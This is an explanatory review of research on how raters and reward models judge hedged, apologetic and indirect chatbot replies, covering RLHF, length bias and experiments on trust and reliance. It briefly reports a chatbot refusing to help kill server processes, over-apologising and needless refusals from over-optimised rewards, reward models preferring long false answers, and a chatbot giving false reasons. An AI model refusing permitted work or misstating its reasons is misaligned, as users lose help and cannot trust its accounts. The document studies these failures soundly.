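# How raters and reward models score hedged, apologetic or indirect chatbot replies

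## How ratings train a chatbot, and what counts as hedging, apology and indirectness

Companies shape a chatbot's style partly by asking people to read two replies to the same question and pick the better one, then using large numbers of these choices to adjust how the chatbot writes. Because people choose between whole replies, their choices reflect wording as well as facts. A reply that opens with "I'm not sure, but" or "I apologise for the confusion" may lose to a blunter one even when the two agree on the substance. Raters might take such openings as a sign that the chatbot knows little about the subject, or they might just find them tiresome. Either way, the chatbot would learn to leave them out, even when it should express doubt.

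### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's wording

This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the standard method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives any reply a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers earn high scores. In this last step, the chatbot is called the *policy model*.

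A *rater* (also called an annotator) sees a prompt and two replies, and marks a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers then usually discard the strength of the opinion and store a *preference pair*, which consists of one prompt, one chosen reply and one rejected reply. A rater who found a hedge faintly irritating and a rater who thought it made the reply useless therefore produce the same record. Lambert also warns that "chosen" only means better than the other reply, and both replies can be wrong.

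Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into strengths. If reply A has the score r_A and reply B has the score r_B, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Reply A, "Cooked rice keeps for four days", scores 1.2. Reply B, "I think cooked rice keeps for about four days", scores 0.7. B's score is 0.5 lower, so the formula predicts that raters will pick it with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.7 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

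Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P(chosen beats rejected) averaged over all the pairs. If a rater picked A in the rice example, that quantity is 0.47. If the rater picked B, which the model considered less likely, it is 0.97, and the correction to the scores is larger. Over many raters, the corrections cancel out when the predicted share matches the actual share. If raters reject the hedged rice reply 62% of the time, it therefore ends up scoring about half a point lower than the other reply.

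The policy model then writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Pushed too far, this can end in nonsense that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the theoretical end point of the process:

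new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two rice replies were equally likely at the start, training with β = 1 makes the plain one 1.65 times as likely as the hedged one, which matches the raters' own odds. With β = 0.1 the plain one becomes about 148 times as likely, so a mild distaste for hedging among raters can nearly eliminate it from the chatbot's replies.

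Developers can skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. They can also replace the human rater with a *judge model*, a general language model instructed to compare or grade replies.

Training on ratings can evidently make a chatbot either too timid or too sure of itself. Lambert lists hedging and over-apologising, along with needless refusals, among the common signs that training had optimised too hard for the reward in early chat models. In late 2023, a user asked Claude 2.1 how to kill all the Python processes on a server, and it apologised and refused to help with "harming processes". Lambert blames such cases on the developers' data guidelines and deployment settings as much as on the training method.

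### The kinds of wording

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) follow linguists in calling an expression of doubt a *weakener* and an expression of certainty a *strengthener*. A weakener is more commonly called a *hedge*. A claim with neither is a *plain statement*. The table gives invented replies to the rice question, including several kinds that are easy to mistake for hedges.

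| Wording | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | "Cooked rice keeps for four days." |
| Hedge | "I think cooked rice keeps for about four days." |
| Strengthener | "Cooked rice definitely keeps for four days." |
| Apology for an error | "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong figure earlier. Cooked rice keeps for four days." |
| Apology that opens a refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't advise on food safety." |
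| Clarifying question | "Did the rice go into the fridge soon after cooking?" |
| "It depends" answer | "That depends on how fast it cooled. Four days if you chilled it at once, less if it stood out." |
| Vague answer | "Rice keeps for a while if you store it properly." |
| Deflection | "A food safety agency would be the best place to ask." |
| Politeness | "Great question! Cooked rice keeps for four days. Enjoy your meal!" |

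Zhou and colleagues searched chatbot replies for markers of doubt and certainty and found 105 weakeners, which express doubt, and 76 strengtheners, which express certainty. Other expressions, such as "fairly sure", fell in between, and some participants relied on them while others did not. Participants relied on plain statements, which have neither kind of marker, about as often as on strengtheners, so a chatbot that never hedges comes across as sure of everything.

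*Indirect replies* include clarifying questions, "it depends" answers, vague answers and deflections, which all hold back a direct answer but have little else in common. An "it depends" answer can express full confidence that the facts vary, and the rice reply in the table is more precise than the plain statement. A vague answer contains no marker of doubt, so a search for words like "perhaps" will miss it.

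A clarifying question expresses doubt about what the user wants, not about the facts, and people sometimes prefer it to a direct answer. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), three annotators compared two ways of handling each of 100 ambiguous questions. One was to ask a clarifying question and then give the one fitting answer, and the other was to list answers to every possible reading. A majority of them favoured the clarifying question on 59% of the questions and the list on 33%, and they split on the rest. This result doesn't show whether people would also prefer a clarifying question to a single confident guess, which is the more common choice in a chat window.

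Linguists use "indirect answer" more narrowly, for a reply to a yes/no question that contains neither word. For *I'd rather just go to bed* (2020), people wrote such replies to questions from an imagined friend, and other people then marked what each reply meant. As a reply to an invitation, "I'd rather just go to bed" clearly means no. A reply can be indirect without being evasive, so a rater who penalizes evasion need not penalize indirectness.

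Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, contrast the rote apology, like a bank's recorded message to callers on hold, with the *categorical apology*, a term from the philosopher Nick Smith. Smith lists twelve typical features, including accepting responsibility, naming the harm, committing to reform and feeling the appropriate emotions. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot apologise in any morally serious sense. Raters, however, score the text of an apology, and that text varies widely. When a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost $130, the reply expressed sympathy and offered to look into the topic again. A chatbot on the search site DuckDuckGo apologised for being unable to supply links to its sources, gave reasons, and later apologised for giving false reasons.

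The two DuckDuckGo apologies served different purposes. An apology for an error comes with news of the error, and an apology that opens a refusal comes with no help, so a low rating in either case may have little to do with the word "sorry". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that people's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, fell by 2.14 points for each standard deviation increase in refusal or disclaimer language in a reply. This result covers refusal and disclaimer language as a whole, so it doesn't show how much an apology alone would lower a rating.

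Politeness is separate from all of these because it changes neither the claim nor the confidence expressed in it, though it tends to appear with hedges and apologies. Lamparth and colleagues name length, flattering agreement, politeness and hedging as features that may rise and fall together but still need separate measures.

### What the studies measure

Chatbots are trained on *overall preference*, the judgement of which reply is better. Experiments often measure something narrower. *Perceived confidence* is how sure a reply sounds, *perceived competence* is how capable the chatbot seems, and *perceived accuracy* is how likely the reply seems to be right. *Reliance* is whether a person acts on the answer or checks it first.

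How confident a reply sounds, how competent the chatbot seems, which reply a reader prefers and whether they check the answer can all vary separately. Someone may take "I think" as a sign of less confidence (a correct reading), consider the chatbot no less competent, still prefer the blunter reply, and then look the answer up. So a finding that hedged replies sound less confident doesn't show that they look incompetent, and if people check hedged replies more often, that may only mean that the hedge worked.

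Overall preference is also a poor guide to what raters say they value. Chen and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much seven qualities of a reply mattered to them and then rated replies from 21 language models. Participants gave factual accuracy an average importance of 88.7 out of 100. Yet among replies to the same prompt, features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusal language, tracked the ratings at least as closely as automatic text measures of the seven qualities did. Those text measures are crude, and people who cared about a quality did favour models that other participants saw as strong on it, so stated values had some bearing on ratings. In medicine the gap can be dangerous. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the clinical answers preferred overall tended to be worse on the dimensions that matter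 for safety.

Zhou and colleagues built a game to measure reliance. Participants saw hard trivia questions about capital cities and the opening words of an answer from an imaginary assistant called Marvin, such as "I think it's". They did not see the answer itself, so they had little besides the wording to guide them. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Other participants played 50 rounds with full answers and a score. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. Marvin was wrong half the time, so always relying on it would average zero points.

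### When a hedge deserves a lower score

*Calibration* is the match between the confidence a reply expresses and how often such replies are right. A chatbot that claims to be 80% sure of a hundred answers and gets eighty right is well calibrated. Words like "perhaps" don't specify a probability, so researchers can instead check whether hedged answers are wrong more often than confident ones. Zhou and colleagues did this for nine models from 2023, using multiple-choice questions with four options. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. Hedging was therefore a useful sign that an answer was less reliable, but the confident answers were still wrong nearly half the time.

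The scored rounds of the Marvin game varied how well expressed confidence matched accuracy. In the calibrated version, right answers came with strengtheners and wrong ones with weakeners. In the first 20 rounds, the overconfident version gave five wrong answers with strengtheners, and the underconfident version gave five right answers with weakeners.

Whether a hedge deserves a lower score depends on whether the answer is correct. A hedge on a correct answer leads the reader to check it unnecessarily, but on a wrong answer it may be the most useful part of the reply. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of hedging with a *minimal pair*, two replies that differ only in the feature under test, here "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". It derives an ideal ordering in which the hedged reply ranks higher only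 when X is wrong.

Ordinary preference data rarely allow such a clean comparison, so they are easy to misread. Suppose each preference pair has one strengthened and one hedged answer, which are right at the same 53% and 32% rates, independently of each other. A rater who ignores wording, picks the correct reply when only one is correct, and otherwise tosses a coin would still choose the strengthened reply about 60% of the time. Hedged replies can therefore lose more often than they win even if raters don't dislike hedging. To detect such a dislike, a study has to hold the answer fixed, or at least know whether it was right.

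### The length confound

Hedges and apologies also add words. The prefix that Fein and colleagues use lengthens a four-word reply to eleven words. Magnus and colleagues quote a 35-word apology from ChatGPT that doesn't address any particular question. Length itself affects ratings, so a study that compares a hedged reply with a plain one is also comparing a longer reply with a shorter one.

Human raters usually prefer longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Chen and colleagues found that ratings in PRISM rose by 5.56 points for each standard deviation of length, more than twice the drop for refusal and disclaimer language. Lambert suggests that long answers feel more thorough and trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. If so, the words that hedging adds to an answer may partly offset raters' dislike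 of the doubt it expresses.

Reward models can be biased towards long answers or against them. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) show one that scored a long, neatly formatted and false account of why leaves change colour at −3.0312, and a short correct one at −3.0468. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives the false answer only a 50.4% chance of winning. But developers who build preference pairs from reward scores often just label the top reply "chosen", so the false answer would enter the data as the winner with no record of the narrow margin. Fein and colleagues found a bias against long answers in several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. When the researchers padded correct solutions to school maths problems from about 171 words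 to about 477, those models more often scored a wrong answer above the correct one. With such a model, part of an apparent penalty on hedging could be a penalty on extra words.

Correcting for length is hard. The rater guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) give length its own five-point scale and note that a wrong answer can still count as succinct, which keeps the two judgements separate. Penalising each word by a fixed amount during training is riskier. Lamparth and colleagues did this and got shorter replies that were also more overconfident and less accurate on open questions. Longer replies are also sometimes better. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one designed to be of higher quality in 99.3% of cases. When the researchers reversed which output was longer and asked the same people again, they still could not fully separate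 a preference for length from a preference for substance, since the added words might contain useful analysis. Hedges are a simpler case, because they add few words and the content of those words is known. Comparing a hedged answer with one that has a strengthener of the same length, such as "I'm completely certain that the answer is X", is fairer than comparing it with the bare answer.

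## Experiments on how people judge hedged and confident answers

An experimenter can change only how confident an answer sounds and see whether people judge it differently. Researchers did this with human speakers long before chatbots existed, and they mostly found that doubtful wording makes a speaker seem less authoritative.

### Witnesses who hedge

In *Language and woman's place* (1973), the linguist Robin Lakoff argued that people expect women to favour expressions of uncertainty and to hold back strong feeling, and that these expectations reflect women's lack of power. She didn't measure how listeners react to hedges.

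*The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) draws on more than 150 hours of tape from every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, in the summer of 1974. Some witnesses filled their answers with hedges ("I think", "kinda"), hesitations ("uh"), polite forms ("sir") and intensifiers ("very", "definitely"), and ended statements on a rising tone. Poor and uneducated witnesses did this most often, and women did it more than men, so the researchers called the style "powerless". When asked how long they had waited for an ambulance, a witness using this style might reply "it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes" instead of "Twenty minutes."

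Actors then recorded testimony in the different styles, and undergraduates at the University of North Carolina rated their impressions of the speakers. Each student heard a randomly assigned version, so the groups had no systematic differences beforehand, and any reliable gap between their ratings had to come from the style. Several of the chatbot studies below also rely on random assignment to identify causes.

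The style did change the ratings. Conley and colleagues concluded that coaching a witness's way of speaking before the trial can make the witness more credible, and they doubted that a judge's instructions to the jury would solve the problem. Developers may likewise struggle to fix the same bias by adding a line to the rater guidelines.

Hedges are only one part of powerless speech, though. Students who marked down a powerless witness may have been reacting to the "uh"s or to the piled-up intensifiers. The courtroom research even counts "definitely" as powerless, while research on chatbots counts it as a strengthener. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) varied only hedges and hesitations in a simulated trial. Listeners gave the highest ratings for authoritativeness and attractiveness when there were few of both, and the two features also affected whether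 listeners thought the defendant guilty. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* found that the effect of hedges on a speaker's perceived authority depended on how expert the speaker was. If the same holds for chatbots, the penalty for a hedge will depend on what users already believe about the chatbot.

### Confident replies and missed errors

Readers pick up confidence from a chatbot's text, even without a voice or face to go on. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 467 people in the United States. GPT-4 had judged a set of political statements true or false and explained each verdict, and GPT-4o then wrote a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation. Each respondent rated four explanations from 0 (not at all assertive) to 10 (extremely assertive), for a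 total of 1,868 ratings. As intended, respondents rated the more assertive versions higher than the less assertive ones. Their ratings also agreed fairly well with the scores of a model trained to measure assertiveness (a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 is an identical ordering and 0 is no relation).

The same ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with GPT-4's certainty, which the researchers estimated from a confidence score the model gave with each verdict. The tone that readers perceived was therefore a very weak guide to how sure the model was. Among the explanations that GPT-4o had softened, the agreement between respondents and the trained measure fell to 0.05. Both gave these explanations lower scores for assertiveness overall, but they differed on which sounded the least sure. Respondents rated only tone, not whether an explanation was right or how capable its writer seemed.

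In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked whether tone changes other judgements. They started with 900 texts, some by language models and some by people, that summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, and a separate group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

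The researchers also mixed in decoys, replies that the same model had written to a different prompt. The decoys were off topic but no less accurate than usual, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked the decoys as less factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form a general impression of a reply and let it influence their answers to specific questions.

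If that is right, a confident tone could improve the first impression and hide mistakes. To test this, the researchers had five models respond to the same kinds of prompt with an extra instruction that raters could not see. One instruction told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it didn't know the topic. Another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. A third asked for words simple enough for a child, and a fourth asked for an expert's technical vocabulary. Including a baseline with no extra instruction, the experiment produced 1,500 outputs and 7,200 annotations, counting quality checks. Three separate groups of raters judged overall quality, errors, and the assertiveness and complexity of the text. The researchers then marked 300 outputs for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

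| Hidden instruction | Outputs with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters missed most factual errors in nearly every condition, although their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They reported about a tenth as many as the researchers did in authoritative replies, about a fifth as many in ordinary ones, and more than half as many in uncertain ones. Raters found the fewest errors in authoritative replies and the most in uncertain ones, while the researchers found the fewest in uncertain replies and considerably more in authoritative ones. The complexity of the replies made little difference to how many errors raters reported. Changes to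 the content of the prompt followed the same pattern, with raters reporting them in 2.6% of authoritative replies and the researchers in 19.3%.

Assertiveness is therefore a confound, because it changes how many errors raters report without changing how many there are. If a company compares two chatbots by counting reported errors, the blunter one can look more accurate even if it is wrong more often. Training on such judgements would reward bluntness.

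The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hedging, however, because the instruction to sound uncertain also changed the content of the replies. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and Hosking and colleagues had to leave refusals out of the error comparison. The remaining replies tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains why the researchers found fewer mistakes in them. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model with this instruction claimed to know little about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. That reply could get a low score for not giving the requested recipe, regardless of its hedging.

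Comparing raters with the researchers partly corrects for such changes in content, since both judged texts written under the same instructions. But the researchers judged only 300 outputs. If they spread these evenly over the five instructions, each row covers about 60, and the difference between 12.5% and 20.3% is about five outputs. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

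Replies with the uncertain instruction received the lowest scores for overall quality, and the authoritative and complex ones scored slightly above the baseline. Across outputs, quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues note that they cannot tell what causes the link with assertiveness, because people may like a reply for being assertive or may see a good reply as more assertive. They asked raters "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", which makes the second explanation more likely because a good reply is persuasive almost by definition.

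All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date. A newer experiment suggests that readers still overlook errors in confident prose. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one explanation each. Every explanation argued step by step for a verdict on whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some were sound, and others had a deliberate flaw, either a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers varied the markers of certainty, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" or "it is evident that" in the confident one. They also checked that these edits didn't change other surface features such as length. The two versions are therefore much closer to a minimal pair than answers produced with a hidden instruction can be.

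Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of those with the original wording and 40.5% of confident ones. Confident wording therefore lowered error reports more than hedging raised them. After adjusting for the kind of flaw and the verdict, Park and colleagues estimate that confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 40%. The raw percentages seem to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones. They average about 46%, close to the expected rate for all explanations together, whereas participants reported errors in roughly 58% of the flawed ones alone. Part of the drop under confident wording may therefore be a drop in false alarms.

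The wording hardly changed the other two measures. On seven-point scales, participants' agreement with the verdict was 3.70 for hedged, 3.85 for original and 3.78 for confident wording, and their trust in the system was 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70. People checked a confident explanation less carefully but did not report trusting it more, so the effect that Hosking and colleagues found on error marks may not carry over to ratings. Such an effect may also be harder to find with moral verdicts, because people bring their own opinions to moral questions and participants mostly trusted the system when they agreed with it (the correlation was 0.82). Hedging could have a larger effect on factual questions about which the reader has no view.

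Even on factual topics, the effect can be small. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants judged chatbot replies labeled as high or low confidence. Across more than 4,000 ratings, perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 with the high label and 3.62 with the low one, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Correct and incorrect replies also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected perceived accuracy as much as actual correctness did. The study tested labels attached to replies rather than hedges within them, so hedged wording might have a larger effect.

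### Relying on an answer or checking it

Two replies can earn similar ratings and still lead people to act differently. In the Marvin game, Zhou and colleagues first showed 25 participants, all in the United States, the opening words of 106 answers each. Participants relied on 89% of answers with strengtheners, 86% of plain statements and 9.5% of hedged answers, and chose to look up the rest.

That average hides a wide range. The table shows how many participants relied on each of several openings.

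| Marvin's opening words | Participants who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly confident it's" | 72% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |

"I think it's" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" both express doubt, yet people were eleven times as likely to rely on the first. A strong reaction to one hedge therefore doesn't show that people react strongly to hedging in general. The figures are rough, since each of the 25 participants accounts for four percentage points. For example, 84% relied on "I'm pretty confident it's" and 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's", though few people would say the two differ that much in meaning.

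New groups of 25 then played the scored rounds with feedback after each one. In the calibrated version, participants learned what Marvin's wording meant within about 20 rounds. After that they relied on 99% of strengthened answers and about 1% of hedged ones. People can use hedges well if the hedges are accurate.

In the first 20 rounds of the overconfident version, five of the 15 answers with strengtheners were wrong. Participants relied on 81% of the strengthened answers and made the right choice in 76% of rounds. This was sensible under the game's scoring, because an answer that is right two times in three earns a third of a point on average and looking it up earns nothing, though Zhou and colleagues describe it as overreliance. A player who followed the wording in every round would have chosen correctly in 15 of the 20, or 75%, about the same as the participants.

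The last 30 rounds are more informative, because Marvin's wording was a perfect guide again. Participants who had met the five overconfident answers still chose correctly only 86% of the time. Those who had met five underconfident answers did badly at first (66%) but recovered to 98%. Unlike early underconfidence, early overconfidence seems to do lasting damage to how people read a chatbot's wording. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the groups were small and Zhou and colleagues removed the worst-scoring 20% of participants to keep out spammers.

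People may prefer an answer that they still want to check, so a reliance rate doesn't measure preference. Checking was also easier in the game than in real life, where people have to actually look the answer up. Participants only had to say that they would, and they gave up at most a point by doing so.

Trivia questions about obscure capitals isolate the effect of wording well, but they probably exaggerate how much wording matters in open conversation, such as when someone asks for help with a cover letter and can judge the result themselves. The first group also read 106 items in a row that differed mainly in how sure Marvin sounded, which would draw anyone's attention to that difference.

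In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested what happens when an AI system hedges in the right places and in the wrong ones. They used recorded puzzle sessions in which a person described a piece and an AI system chose one to place. The person could not see the system's pieces, so a description such as "the pink piece" might fit several of them. The researchers recruited 210 people in the United Kingdom to take the describer's role. For each recorded turn, participants estimated how likely the system was to have chosen the right piece and how confident it sounded, then said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The system had chosen the right piece about 36% of the time.

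Chance assigned each participant to one of five versions of the same turns.

| Version | Participants | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Apparent confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 41 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 42 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 42 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
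| Description, with hedges where the system was uncertain | 42 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 43 | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

People who saw only the original messages accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. The second version added a precise description of the piece, which let people catch some mistakes even though the system sounded just as sure. The third version also added hedges, which the researchers placed only on wrong moves, using their knowledge of the correct piece. On those 36 turns, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge. Acceptance of right moves went from 79% to 74%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The hedged messages were only about a word longer on average, so length is unlikely to explain the drop.

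These turns also give the most direct evidence of what readers take a hedge to mean. Hedging cut the system's apparent confidence by 50 points, from 86.5 to 36.3, but cut the estimated likelihood that the piece was right by only 17 points, from 63.4 to 46.1. Participants took the hedge more as a statement of doubt than as a sign that the answer was wrong. By contrast, people who could see the board thought the system sounded very confident (83.3) but gave it only a 53.7% chance of being right. Poelitz and colleagues did not ask how competent the system seemed in general, so these figures would not show a lasting loss of respect for a system that hedges. Participants' choices also did not change anything in the recorded sessions, so the acceptance rates describe what people said they would do.

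A real chatbot doesn't know in advance which of its answers are wrong, so for the fourth version the researchers measured how widely the system spread its belief over the available pieces and added the same hedge wherever the spread passed a threshold. In this study, that measure was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones, and the method hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. Acceptance of the hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%, but the researchers report this drop only as description because there were so few such moves.

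Over one pass through those 42 turns, the percentages mean that the hedges prevented about five wrong acceptances and about five right ones. Raters who mark down hedges from a system like this one therefore discard little useful information. The hedges that researchers placed only on wrong moves were much more useful, but a rater who sees a single reply cannot tell which kind of hedge it contains.

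## Experiments on how people judge chatbot apologies

Unlike a hedge, an apology usually follows a wrong answer, when the user may already have lost some trust in the chatbot. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that made-up answers had left their trust in chatbots unchanged, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant one. The amount of trust an apology has to repair therefore varies widely, and some users have lost none.

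### Rote, explanatory and empathic apologies

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of apology. A rote apology is a bare "I'm sorry". An explanatory apology adds how the mistake happened, and an empathic one adds how it may have affected the user.

The 162 participants read short chats between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, cited a paper that didn't exist, or suggested nursing and teaching after Alice said she liked problem solving and working in teams. Alice pointed out the mistake, and participants chose between two corrections that differed only in the apology. Everyone judged all three pairs of corrections for each mistake.

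The researchers ranked the apologies with the Bradley–Terry model.

| Mistake | Order of preference | Statistically reliable differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| Stereotyped career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic beat the other two |
| All mistakes together | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |

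About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they liked the explanation. But in the careers chat, the explanation traced the bias to the chatbot's training data, and some participants read that as an excuse. Length can't explain why the expression of empathy won in that chat, because it had 14 words and the explanation had 25. Length may have mattered in the other chats, since the rote apology was always the shortest and always ranked last. Among participants who did choose a rote apology, 61% praised it for being short and direct.

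Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people had no clear preference after the invented citation because that mistake has no close parallel in human conversation. The explanation, that the chatbot writes from patterns in its training data without checking them, may also have given people a reason to doubt the replacement citation too. Across all three mistakes, about 7% of those who rejected an explanatory apology said that the explanation made the chatbot less credible.

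Participants' traits modestly shifted their choices. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much they enjoyed casual chat with a chatbot, the odds of choosing an empathic apology rose by about 15% and the odds of choosing a rote one fell by about 13%. The odds of choosing an explanation rose by about 22% for each extra point in how much they wanted to understand, predict and control chatbots.

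Only about 1% of the people who chose an explanatory or empathic apology gave as a reason that it made the chatbot seem intelligent or competent. Participants also rated whether they would trust the chatbot's next answer, and were more willing to after the booking error than after the other two mistakes. But they gave one rating for each kind of mistake, so the study can't show which apology restored the most trust.

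### Apologising compared with just correcting the mistake

Every reply in that experiment contained "I'm sorry", so the rankings don't show whether people want an apology. Some participants found the replies too long, and Ashktorab and colleagues left testing a version without an apology to future work. No published experiment on a modern chatbot seems to compare the same correction with and without an apology, though several come close.

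In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim partway through, such as that spinach is exceptionally rich in iron. Later, either Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or a web page corrected the claim. Belief in the claim fell about equally in all three groups. On seven-point scales, people whom Drew had corrected rated it 5.59 for trustworthiness and 5.52 for expertise, while the other two groups rated it between 4.7 and 4.8 on both.

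Drew therefore fared better after admitting a mistake than after someone else exposed it. Sen and Lee go further, concluding that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility, but they collected ratings only at the end and had no group in which the mistake stayed hidden. They also did not vary how Drew acknowledged the mistake, so the advantage may have nothing to do with apologetic wording.

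*Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (Mahmood and Huang, 2023) compared an apology with compensation. Forty people ordered shopping through a mock smart speaker that sometimes confused homophones such as "flour" and "flower". After fixing the mistake, the speaker either apologised and explained the mix-up or offered a $10 credit. On five-point scales, participants rated the apologetic assistants warmer (3.98 against 3.80) but were more satisfied with how the compensating ones handled the error (4.47 against 4.22). Mahmood and Huang also conclude that compensation made the assistants seem more competent, but this is unreliable because the competence scores they print are identical to the warmth scores and favour the apology.

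Older studies of robots give mixed results on whether apologising makes a robot seem more competent. Magnus and colleagues cite an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which apologies made robots seem both more competent and more likeable. Mahmood and Huang cite another in which people liked a robot that apologised but thought it less capable than one that showed it knew why the error had happened and how to fix it. The two results are compatible if an apology is better than nothing and a demonstrated fix is better still. According to the summary of robot studies in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies that accept the blame can restore trust better than denials, but apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective at restoring a robot's perceived ability as its failures add up.

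The nearest evidence on willingness to continue comes from real use. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates, dating from December 2022 to January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of a student returning the next week, ahead of every kind of completed task. Engagement was lower when ChatGPT stated a limitation and declined before trying. Ammari and colleagues think that students value seeing a breakdown acknowledged and repaired. However, students who complain about a wrong answer, and so prompt an apology, may already be the most committed users, and the logs aren't enough to separate these explanations.

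### Warmth, competence and the single label

An apology admits a mistake, which bears on competence, and expresses concern for the user, which bears on warmth. If the user has already pointed out the mistake, as Alice did, the apology mostly adds concern. If the user hadn't noticed the mistake, the apology also reveals it, and so could make the chatbot seem both kinder and less capable.

People can judge warmth and competence separately, though the two judgements overlap. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), the warmest version of a language model scored 2.83 points higher on perceived warmth than the least warm one. The most competent version scored 2.97 points higher on perceived competence than the least competent one, and 0.86 points higher on perceived warmth.

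A preference label records which reply a rater chose, but not how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. Suppose an apology adds 0.5 to a reply's score by making it warmer and subtracts 0.3 by making the chatbot seem less competent. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the apologetic reply would beat the same reply without the apology about 55% of the time. It would win just as often if the apology added 0.2 for warmth and had no effect on perceived competence. A reward model fitted to these choices would learn the same 0.2 bonus in both cases.

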